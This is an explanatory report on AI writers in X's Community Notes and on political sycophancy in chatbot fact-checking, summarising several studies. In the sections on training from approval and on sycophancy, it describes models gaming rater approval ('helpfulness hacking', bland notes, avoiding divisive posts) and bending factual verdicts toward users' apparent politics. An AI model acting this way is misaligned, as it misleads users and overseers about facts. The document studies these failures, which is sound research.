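X supplies the posts in four feeds, based on how many users seem to want a correction. Users can formally request a note, and X also counts indirect signals, such as users asking Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed averages 428 posts a day and the largest 24,389. Posts usually enter the largest feed first and move into smaller ones as requests accumulate, so the smallest feed has the highest concentration of posts worth correcting but receives them late. In June 2026, the median post was already more than ten hours old in the smallest feed, compared with about three hours in the largest.

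New writers see only the smallest feed. To get more, they need at least 100 notes and a good record with raters, which X measures by the hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + undecided notes)

If 14 of a writer's 100 notes are Helpful, 4 are Not Helpful and 82 are undecided, its hit rate is 10% (14 minus 4, out of 100). A writer can submit 50 notes a day at that rate, 200 at 15%, and the maximum of 500 at 20%. The main version of the calculation covers two weeks and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for correcting obscure posts. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, its quota falls to two a day.

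This standard is demanding. Measured in roughly the same way, 10.4% of volunteers' notes are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit only five notes a day.

### From 240,000 drafts to 3,600 visible notes

X itself is the interface's largest user, through its Community Writer. If the candidate's post appears in a feed, a selection model first estimates whether any note on it would probably reach Helpful status. It uses the post's text, the number of views and replies, and the outcomes of earlier notes on the same author's posts. It discards about 83% of posts in the largest feed.

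Two versions of Grok then research the post separately. One is the ordinary Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data, including what people found helpful. Both can search the web and X, examine images and video, and decline to write anything. Each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best of them.

Several programs then check the chosen drafts and can reject them. A customised Grok model predicts whether raters will approve the note. A second program compares the note with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, to avoid repeating a recent mistake. If the post contains a picture or video, a third checks screenshots of the post and of every page the note links to. If the note claims that a picture is old, the linked page must contain exactly the same picture. This is useful source tracing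 because it tests the evidence as well as the wording.

After submission, the Community Writer checks the ratings every 60 seconds. It has access to the number of ratings from each of three viewpoint groups, and it deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. If a note stays undecided, the program may write revised versions one hour and three hours later.

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and made about 40,000 submissions, about 3,600 of which led to a Helpful note. It wrote 41% of all notes proposed on X and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, but its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Early deletion partly explains this low share of ratings, since a deleted note collects no more. The daily number of Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

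Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had no note from a human. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note, found it good enough and decided not to write their own. But volunteers might never have written notes on some of those posts, and might have corrected others if the AI had not done so first. AI had proposed no note for at least 30% of the posts with Helpful notes, so volunteers were still finding many that the programs missed.

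### A field test against human writers

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison with volunteers. Li and Bakker, two MIT researchers who had earlier written about Community Notes with X's team, built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast gathered evidence, with instructions to look for sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5 mini then decided whether to write a note. It declined 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

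Raters were divided into three groups by rater factor, and all three groups rated the AI's notes more favourably. The table shows the average share of "Helpful" ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The advantage shrinks towards both political extremes, and more steeply on the right. Li and Bakker estimated it with a statistical model that also accounts for how generously each person usually rates. On the rating scale from 0 to 1, the AI's advantage with someone whose rater factor is *f* is

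0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

where negative values of *f* are on the left and positive ones on the right. At the centre, the advantage is about 0.10. It is still 0.10 at −0.5 but only 0.01 at +0.5. It disappears at about +0.55, and beyond that point the formula predicts that raters prefer the human notes. On the left, it lasts until about −1.0. So the finding that all three groups preferred AI notes does not extend to everyone within those groups. The formula is a simple curve, and may be inaccurate at the extremes, but it suggests that strongly right-leaning raters are the hardest for the AI to win over. A note on a divisive subject may need exactly those people's approval.

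Despite the better ratings, only 13.1% of the AI's notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while volunteers could write immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the bridging formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Raters may also have judged the second note they saw by what they had learned from the first.

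Li and Bakker tried several fairer comparisons:

- When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had an average helpfulness of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.
- Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of the AI's and 27.0% of the human notes reached Helpful status.
- For notes written within an hour of each other, the rates were 21.6% and 22.8%.
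- When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, people preferred the AI's note 54.4% of the time.

The differences in the rate of Helpful notes in the second and third comparisons could easily be due to chance. Overall, this AI writer did about as well as the volunteers, and probably a little better, which is a more modest result than the table of ratings suggests.

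Raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and less often called the AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But they said a note was "not needed" in 36.6% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes, against 25.7% for human notes. The program sometimes mistook jokes, satire or personal opinions for factual claims. There was no significant difference in how often raters called AI and human notes incorrect.

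### Seven months of notes

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a broader study from an American free-market think tank, found a much larger AI advantage. It covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. AI notes reached Helpful status 18.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for human notes. On political subjects, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. Volunteers continued to write between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, so AI added notes without visibly replacing human ones, at least in those months.

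Among notes that got a decision, R Street found that 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes succeeded. R Street considers this a purer test of quality, but only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes ever got a decision, and those notes may differ from the rest. R Street also estimates that raters could nearly double the number of visible AI notes by working through 7,040 neglected ones. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those already decided, which may be too optimistic because people could have ignored some of them for good reason.

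### Letting raters change the draft

Since February 2026, X has also let people suggest changes to AI drafts. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a "collaborative note". Contributors rate it and comment, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written by 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

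About 40% of the suggestions challenged a factual claim, and another 21% said whether the post needed a note. Nearly half contained nothing that others could verify. Grok adopted 37.7% of criticisms of its sources but only 1.2% of value judgements. In the crime example, it would be much more likely to act on "this table covers only one city" than on "the governor deserves this".

After feedback, the final versions were generally rated as more helpful than the first drafts. Notes with more revisions improved more, though their scores often fell before they rose. Suggestions from people at the political extremes were associated with smaller improvements.

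Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. One likely reason is that few people rated them. The typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the typical human note had 23. X treats each version as a new note, so old ratings don't carry over, and only 40.9% of people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some ratings forward. The notes may still be worth having, since 76.5% of the posts that received them had no other note.

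### Why the success rates conflict

Taken at face value, these studies disagree about whether AI or human notes do better.

| Study | AI notes reaching Helpful status | Human notes reaching Helpful status | Notes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | One AI writer and volunteers, on the same set of posts |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 |
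| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | All ordinary notes, February to May 2026 |

Much of the conflict is about which human notes to count. Li and Bakker included only volunteers' notes on posts that enough users had flagged. Such posts get attention, so notes on them collect ratings. R Street counted every human note, including those on posts that hardly anyone saw. In 17.6% of the human notes in its data, volunteers judged the post not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Leaving them out would raise the human success rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%. AI writers can't submit such notes, so their success rate isn't lowered in this way.

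Leaving out deleted notes can also inflate a writer's success rate. If a writer submits 100 notes, 9 reach Helpful status and it deletes 40 that get poor early ratings, its success rate rises from 9% to 15% when the deleted notes aren't counted. DiResta and the editors of Indicator included deleted notes and found a success rate of about 9% for X's own AI accounts, similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific volunteers.

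These percentages measure how often a writer's notes are approved, not how accurate they are. They partly depend on which posts the writer chooses, how early it submits notes, and whether it removes notes that weren't approved.

### Who was writing the AI notes

AI writers quickly became dominant on X's Community Notes. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that by November 2025 the most prolific contributor was an AI account, and 174 of its 1,143 notes were rated Helpful. In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of visible notes so far that month. It attributed the bots' growing influence to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street warned about relying on a few operators whose identities were unknown.

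Most of these notes came from X itself. The company disclosed this in the paper by Miller and colleagues, in the Community Writer's published code, and in posts by its head of Community Notes engineering, Jay Baxter. On 16 October 2026, DiResta and Indicator reported that six accounts running the Community Writer had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September, and 55% of all notes that reached Helpful status. They concluded that X had taken back much of the power it had given its users.

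X defends its program by saying it has no special privileges. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer runs separately from the company's internal systems, gets posts only through the public interface, and faces the same entry tests and quotas as every other AI writer. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported that X had promised at launch to hold AI notes to the same standard as human ones. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them.

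Human raters do filter out AI-written notes. About 91% of the notes that the Community Writer submitted in June did not reach Helpful status, and either camp of raters can block X's notes just as it can block anyone else's.

But outsiders compete at a disadvantage even under equal rules. The evidence needed to correct a post is often in another post on X, and outsiders must pay for Grok or for access to X's data to find it. DiResta and Indicator point out that X's engineers can use both for free. DiResta must pay to run a program on election rumours, while some people who post the rumours earn money from them. Li and Bakker's budget for AI models limited the size of their sample. Few volunteers or academics could afford to produce 240,000 drafts in a month, as the Community Writer did in June.

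Writers that submit many notes have further advantages. To see live ratings and the largest feed, a writer needs at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones in 90 days. At a hit rate of 10%, that means submitting at least 1,000 notes. Running several accounts also multiplies the quota. The Community Writer submitted about 1,430 notes a day in June, nearly three times the limit for a single account. Others may run several accounts too, but they would have to pay for the extra drafts. Outsiders can still reach many readers. Young reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that his project's notes had been seen more than 700,000 times in three weeks.

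The strongest reason for concern is the Community Writer's control over what raters get to judge. If the program overlooked one politician's posts, raters could not correct the imbalance by voting on its notes. These studies contain no evidence that it does this. An auditor could check by comparing the posts in the feeds with those the program wrote about, which is easier because X publishes its code and ratings.

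### What a model learns from approval

People's approval is a goal of CN Grok's training as well as the test for its notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* had proposed a method for this in 2025, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. An LLM drafts a note, and a second model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate it. A program uses these predictions to calculate the helpfulness score the note would get under the bridging formula. Training then adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring drafts more likely.

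Three drafts about the candidate's crime claim illustrate what a model could learn from this. In this example, the two camps have the same number of raters, and the overall average and leniency again add up to 0.3.

| Draft | Average rating from opponents | Average rating from supporters | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False. Violent crime rose by 30%. It did not double." | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
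| "Police figures show a rise from 400 to 520 per 100,000 residents, or 30%." | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "Crime can be measured in several ways, and short-term figures need context." | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The second draft is better than the first because it keeps the evidence and drops a word that annoys supporters. The third draft is true and offends nobody, but readers no longer learn whether crime doubled. The score rises by the same amount each time, so training on it would encourage both changes. Real raters might well mark the third draft down for missing the point, and the more reliably they do so, the less serious the problem is.

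*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* warns that notes could become bland and "optimally inoffensive", and that models could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, which it calls "helpfulness hacking". It suggests rewarding variety as well as approval, and showing raters a debate in which one AI model attacks the note and another defends it. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, doctors checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. But AI was not yet writing notes for the system, and approval may become a weaker sign of accuracy once models are trained to obtain it.

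An earlier project, *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), tried to find agreement by combining notes. It started from the finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one, as *Needs More Ratings* (2026) recounts. An LLM merged the existing proposals into new notes, and a model trained to predict helpfulness scored them. Merging could combine one note's clear explanation with another's better source. It could also drop a sentence that one camp disliked, even if that sentence contained the correction. De, Bakker and colleagues tested the merged notes on recruited participants, not on X, and people's preference for a merged note would not show whether merging had combined the proposals' strengths or removed the correction.

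A model can also avoid hard claims by not writing notes on them. The Community Writer's selection model learns from whether a post received a Helpful note. No correction appeared under the false posts about the Los Angeles vote count, so in training data they would look the same as posts that needed no correction. The deletion model may similarly learn to remove accurate notes that one camp rejects.

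The quota gives every AI writer a reason to do the same. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about 39% of notes on scams reach Helpful status, compared with 6.9% of notes on the 2024 American election. If these were writers' hit rates, the quota would let one that covered only scams submit 500 notes a day, of which 195 would be displayed. One that covered only the election could submit 28, of which about two would be displayed. The scam writer's success rate would be roughly six times as high, but it would have roughly a hundred times as many notes displayed. Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, describes a program that deliberately concentrates on political misinformation and will probably have a low helpfulness rating as a result.

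The evidence somewhat supports the more hopeful explanation, that AI writers win approval by writing better notes. R Street found that AI writers had their largest relative advantages on subjects that included politics, where a writer that only avoided trouble would have little to gain. In Li and Bakker's data, raters were about equally likely to say that AI and human notes addressed the claim, and they criticized both about equally often for missing key points. Raters didn't find the AI's notes any clearer, so its advantage seems to come more from sources and neutral wording. But these comparisons cover only posts that the AI chose to write about. Li and Bakker's program also had no special training on raters' approval, so it is better evidence of what an ordinary LLM does than of the effects of such training.

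A direct test would give a model the same false posts before and after training on ratings, including some that divide the parties. If training taught the model to avoid divisive claims, it would decline more of those posts than before or write more notes that don't address the central claim. If training improved the writing instead, neither would increase. Experts who did not know which version had written a note could judge whether it addressed the claim and whether it was accurate. X already has much of the material for such a test, because CN Grok and the ordinary Grok 4.20 research the same posts, and on a random 10% of posts the Community Writer may submit notes from both. The two models also have different instructions, so X would have to give them the same ones to isolate the effect of training.

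## Sycophancy: verdicts that bend toward the user's beliefs

An AI note writer trained on approval has to please both camps with the same note, because everyone who opens the post sees it. A chatbot answers each person separately, so it can tell the candidate's supporters one thing about crime and the governor's supporters another.

A fact-checker is sycophantic if its verdict, or how firmly it states the verdict, changes with the user's beliefs while the evidence stays the same. The user may have stated those beliefs, or the model may have inferred them from a stored profile or the user's wording. Sycophancy differs from speaker bias, in which the verdict changes with who made the claim.

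### Where tailoring ends

Agreeing with a user is often correct, as when someone correctly says that violent crime rose by 30%. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning that a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, also distinguishes accepting a user's false factual claim from always taking the user's side in a moral dispute. A fact-checker should avoid both, but only accepting false claims makes its verdicts wrong.

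A fact-checker can adapt a lot to a user without being sycophantic. It can use a farming example for a farmer or a gentler tone with someone who is upset. It can also cite a newspaper the user respects, provided the newspaper reports the same police figures. If the newspaper left them out, citing it instead would change what the user learns.

An AI fact-checker should also change its verdict when a user supplies new evidence. If a supporter of the candidate links to a notice showing that the police changed how they count crimes, the verdict may have to change from "false" to "unverifiable". The same link from a supporter of the governor should have the same effect. Repeating the claim more angrily is not evidence, and a story about a burgled shop is evidence of one burglary but only weak evidence about the crime rate.

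Some cases are harder to judge:

- **A softened verdict.** The checker tells one user "false" and another "not quite right". This is only politeness if both come away thinking the claim equally unlikely. A developer could test that by showing each answer to other readers and asking how likely they think the claim is.
- **An omitted fact.** The checker tells the candidate's supporters that crime rose and the governor's supporters that it did not double. Both statements are true, but each group gets only the half it likes. Both need the 30% figure.
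- **A true answer to a loaded question.** A user asks how much crime has risen "since the governor stopped prosecuting criminals". Answering "30%" is accurate but lets the false premise stand. A checker that misses the premise for everyone has made an ordinary mistake. It is sycophantic if it corrects the premise only for users who seem to like the governor.

### How models learn to agree

Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in language models in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Sharma and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The usual explanation is that models are trained on human approval. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. If people prefer answers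 that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked this explanation against three collections of human preferences. In one from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. People often preferred agreement when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

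People do not always reward flattery, and whether they do depends heavily on whom developers ask and how. A model could still learn a general habit of agreeing from the many cases where agreeing was right. The researchers could not test this because they examined the preferences without training a model on them.

AI judges, which now do some of the grading in training, can add to sycophancy. When researchers asked Claude Opus to write criteria for "social harmony", it produced a rule rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria favoured the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The difference is modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce one.

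Stored profiles had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with or without a paragraph describing the user. A matching profile placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 21.4 (GPT-4o mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. The profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the message.

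Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. These users were synthetic and their messages were designed to elicit agreement, so the figures are not everyday error rates.

Conversation can have a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed more when they had access to earlier exchanges or a summary of the user's personality. In the Meta tests, a long personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, while an equally long one about science and coding lowered it slightly.

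### What users say and who they seem to be

A user's stated opinions or group membership can reveal their political side. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and paired each with a short invented news item containing evidence for both sides. One item reported that after air-quality rules became stricter, new renewable energy investment rose 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose 12%.

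Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a description of the user's political type, with a first-person opinion from the user, and with both the description and the opinion. The descriptions came from a Pew Research Center typology with nine groups, such as "Progressive Left" and "Committed Conservatives". Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers subtracted each model's score in the no-information condition from its scores in the other three.

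The description alone moved all 13 models toward the position they associated with such a person. Most also moved toward a stated opinion, but the models that moved most in response to the description tended to move least in response to the opinion. The table shows the difference between each model's average shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users.

| Model | Political description only | Stated opinion only |
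|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative number means it moved away from the user's opinion, leaning left when the user argued for the right. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. A developer who tested only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's strong reaction to political descriptions.

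Together, the two signals produced a smaller shift than the sum of their separate effects. The average size of the combined shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. When the signals conflicted, some models followed the description of the user over the opinion the user expressed. If a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B shifted to the right by almost seven points.

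Reactions to a description were also harder to spot in the text. The judges found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts when the model knew nothing about the user, compared with 20% after a description and 28% after a stated opinion.

These results concern stances on policy, not factual verdicts. A comment that dwells on compliance costs may lean right without containing an error. The scores also depend on AI judges, whose ratings correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings in a check of 100 comments. Finally, the instructions asked for an opinion and said the analysis was for a user with the given background. Some models may reasonably have taken this as a request to write from that user's point of view.

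### Moving toward users, or favouring some of them

A model can treat users differently without being sycophantic toward all of them. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users argued with four Qwen and Llama models. In one version, left-leaning and right-leaning users defended the same position for different reasons. Both might oppose a tax increase, the left-leaning user because it burdened workers and the right-leaning user because the state was overreaching.

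The models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-leaning user's argument. They accepted even conservative positions from 37.0% of left-leaning users, compared with 10.8% of users on the radical right. The ranking of users stayed the same when two opponents argued in one conversation, so the models were not just agreeing with whoever spoke last. This looks more like a political lean than sycophancy, although the models may have been reacting to the users' reasons rather than the users.

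Retraining changed the pattern. After further training on political articles from Wikipedia, the smallest Qwen model favoured left-leaning over right-leaning users by 13.1 points. After training on the corresponding articles from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, the difference was 1.2 points in the other direction. A developer can therefore change whose arguments a model accepts without writing any instructions about politics.

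*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that models' answers shifted much more when users said they were conservative than when they said they were progressive. The study gave six models 500 survey questions that divide the parties. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

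The two findings are compatible because a model that starts on the left has more room to move right. It can move a long way toward a conservative's opinions and still accept fewer conservative arguments. The studies also used different models and tasks. Similar shifts occur outside the United States. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a Brazilian study in which all 21 models moved toward the user's side.

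### When the question has a factual answer

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots' factual answers directly. In January and February 2026, they had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o and Grok without naming their ideology. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions.

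One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" in about 60–70% of its answers to the most conservative character, compared with over 85% for the centrist and liberal ones. Grok's rate fell less, from about 75% for the liberal characters to 65% for the most conservative one. Most of the other answers hedged, for example by acknowledging "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence.

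The chatbots answered "there is no credible evidence of widespread fraud" more often to people who seemed likely to dislike a flat "no". A careful fact-checker might prefer the longer answer, but then everyone should get it.

The effect nearly disappeared on other subjects. ChatGPT rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good almost every time, whoever asked. Grok still rejected it about 85–90% of the time in the conversations where the most conservative character lowered its rate. Both chatbots almost always attributed global warming mainly to human activity. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that models adjust their answers to the user when a question leaves room for hedging, but not when a hedge would sound like misinformation.

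These results suggest that sycophancy affects factual verdicts less than political opinions, and that it mostly changes how firm the verdicts are. The same study's main figure, that the chatbots converged toward users' initial views in 60–90% of conversations, is weaker evidence about facts because some of the characters' views were reasonable. A chatbot should agree, for example, that elections should be secure.

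The researchers think they probably overestimated the effect, because their characters expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. GPT-4o also had a known problem with sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to it in April 2025. Newer models may do better.

### Measuring the verdict gap

Suppose the candidate is a Republican and the governor a Democrat. A tester asks a chatbot about two false claims: that violent crime has doubled, which helps the candidate, and that it has fallen, which helps the governor. The tester asks about each claim 100 times as a user who reveals nothing, 100 times as a left-leaning user and 100 times as a right-leaning one. Every conversation is new, and the model always receives the same police table, because if it searched the web, different wording could bring up different evidence.

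The table shows how often the chatbot correctly answers "false". Otherwise it answers "true".

| Claim | Neutral user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime has doubled | 90% | 98% | 70% |
| Violent crime has fallen | 90% | 70% | 98% |
| Average | 90% | 84% | 84% |

The averages for the two partisan users are identical, so a report of accuracy by party would show nothing wrong. A chatbot that was right 84% of the time on both claims, whoever asked, would get the same averages. To tell the two apart, the tester has to compare users on each claim:

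verdict gap = share of "true" verdicts for users whom the claim suits − share for users whom it does not suit

The gap is 30% − 2%, or 28 points, for the first claim and also 28 points for the second. If the tester always subtracted the left-leaning user's share from the right-leaning user's, the results would be +28 and −28, which cancel out. With 100 conversations per user, chance could move each gap by about nine points in either direction. More conversations would narrow that margin, but two claims would still be far too few to describe a chatbot in general.

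The test should include true claims too. If a true claim fits the user's beliefs, sycophancy makes the correct verdict more likely, so a sycophantic chatbot can gain accuracy on some claims while losing it on others. The tester should also record the chatbot's confidence. A chatbot that tells every user a claim is false, but is 95% sure with one user and 70% sure with another, is still adjusting to the user even though its verdict gap is zero.

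The neutral user is a less reliable baseline than it seems. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the user had revealed nothing, 75% of the models' choices were the answer that Democrats favour. In response to a separate question, the models mostly guessed that the user was a researcher, pollster or academic. Tests can avoid relying on that baseline by comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning users with each other. Fu and colleagues' results are also a reason to test stated opinions and political descriptions separately.

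### Keeping the user out of the verdict

A developer could hide who is asking from the part of the system that decides the verdict. One program would extract the claim and any evidence the user supplied. A second would judge them without access to the profile or conversation, and a third would write the reply. Fu and colleagues cite a related proposal by Christian and Mazor (2026), who report that "self-blinding" and "counterfactual self-simulation" reduce sycophancy. Self-blinding keeps the biasing information from the model, while self-simulation has it work out what it would have answered without that information. Removing the information seems safer than having a model ignore a profile it has already read.

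Removing a user's profile or hiding a poster's name can still leave clues to their politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could often infer people's politics from what they wrote online, and were most accurate when most confident. Word choice alone can change an answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched policy questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Switching terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven openly available models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

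Restating the claim in plain words, which also guards against speaker bias, would remove many of these clues. But the program that restates it still receives the user's wording, and could turn "crime has doubled" into "crime has risen" for a user who seems to want the claim confirmed. The second program would then correctly rate the weaker claim "true" without checking the one the user asked about.

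Hiding information in only one place can also give false reassurance. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system in which several models score political statements and see which models produced the other scores. Hiding the models' names at one stage changed almost nothing because influences from different stages cancelled out. The names' effect showed only when they were hidden at every stage. The study covered model names and just 30 statements, but a user's profile could likewise influence a verdict by several routes.

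Changing the model's internal activity is not yet a reliable alternative. After Tam removed the main partisan signal from a small Llama model, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care".

### Fixed verdicts and consistent training

A developer can have one program reach a verdict without any information about the user, and prevent later programs from changing it. The explanation can then suit the reader, with familiar examples or a gentler tone. But it can also undermine the verdict, for example if a reply calls a claim about crime false and then gives four paragraphs on why people are right to worry about crime. To catch this, the developer could remove the verdict from the explanation and ask readers which verdict it supports. If their answers depend on which user the explanation was written for, the explanations are still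 sycophantic.

Developers can also train for consistency by presenting the same claim from users of different parties and rewarding matching verdicts. The training would also have to reward correct verdicts, because a model that calls every claim false is perfectly consistent. Judging correctness requires a reference standard that both parties have reason to accept.

Telling a model to play a neutral role is unlikely to be enough to prevent sycophancy. Fu and colleagues gave five models left-wing, centrist or right-wing roles. The roles changed the models' initial answers, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users then shifted those answers.

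A developer under pressure to prove a chatbot's independence might overcorrect and train it to contradict people, but its verdicts would still depend on the user. Kimi's shift away from stated opinions is no more neutral than Llama's shift toward them, and in a test of factual claims it would produce a negative verdict gap. Some tests would reward contradicting users. The Meta researchers' measure counts a failure to challenge a bad claim but not an unjustified challenge to a good one, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Many models already reject too many true claims, so training them to disagree more could easily make them worse fact-checkers.

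### Trusted by both camps, on different facts

Suppose 40% of right-leaning users and 20% of left-leaning users believe that violent crime has doubled. They all ask the sycophantic chatbot from the table and accept its verdict. Afterwards, 30% of the right-leaning users and 2% of the left-leaning ones believe it. Both groups are more accurate than before, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 28.

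Both groups might also trust the chatbot more. Each gets its preferred answer more often than it would from a consistent checker, and neither sees what the other was told. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people resist a chatbot when they think it favours the other party, and a sycophantic one gives them little reason to think so. Its mistakes would also do more harm than random ones, because they would go to the people most inclined to believe them. A study by He et al. found that wrong verdicts change beliefs too.

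The rise in trust is a prediction, since most of these experiments used simulated users, who had no trust to gain or lose. It would probably depend on people not comparing answers. If a supporter of the candidate and a supporter of the governor compared screenshots, they would see that the chatbot had judged the same claim differently for each of them, and both would have reason to doubt everything else it had told them.

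## Independence from owners and governments

Users can compare screenshots to see whether a chatbot gives them different answers, but this won't reveal a change its owner has made for everyone. If the company instructed its chatbot overnight to treat police figures as unreliable, supporters of the candidate and of the governor would all get the same new answer about crime, and none of them would know why it had changed.

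A fact-checker is independent of an interested party, such as an owner, a funder or a government, if that party cannot secretly change the fact-checker's verdicts. Someone can always change an AI system, if only to repair it. When changes are public, critics can object to them and readers can take them into account.

Independence differs from neutrality. Volunteers who answer to nobody could still dislike the candidate and judge every claim from that campaign harshly. The governor's press office could run a checker that faithfully reports the police table, including the 30% rise, but the governor could have its answer changed the night before the election. A checker's past accuracy is good evidence about its future verdicts only if outsiders would notice a change to the system.

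### Where an owner can intervene

| Point of control | What an owner could do about the crime claim | What an outsider could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add many articles saying that crime doubled | Very little, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Further training | Reward answers that help the candidate | A shift between versions, but not its cause |
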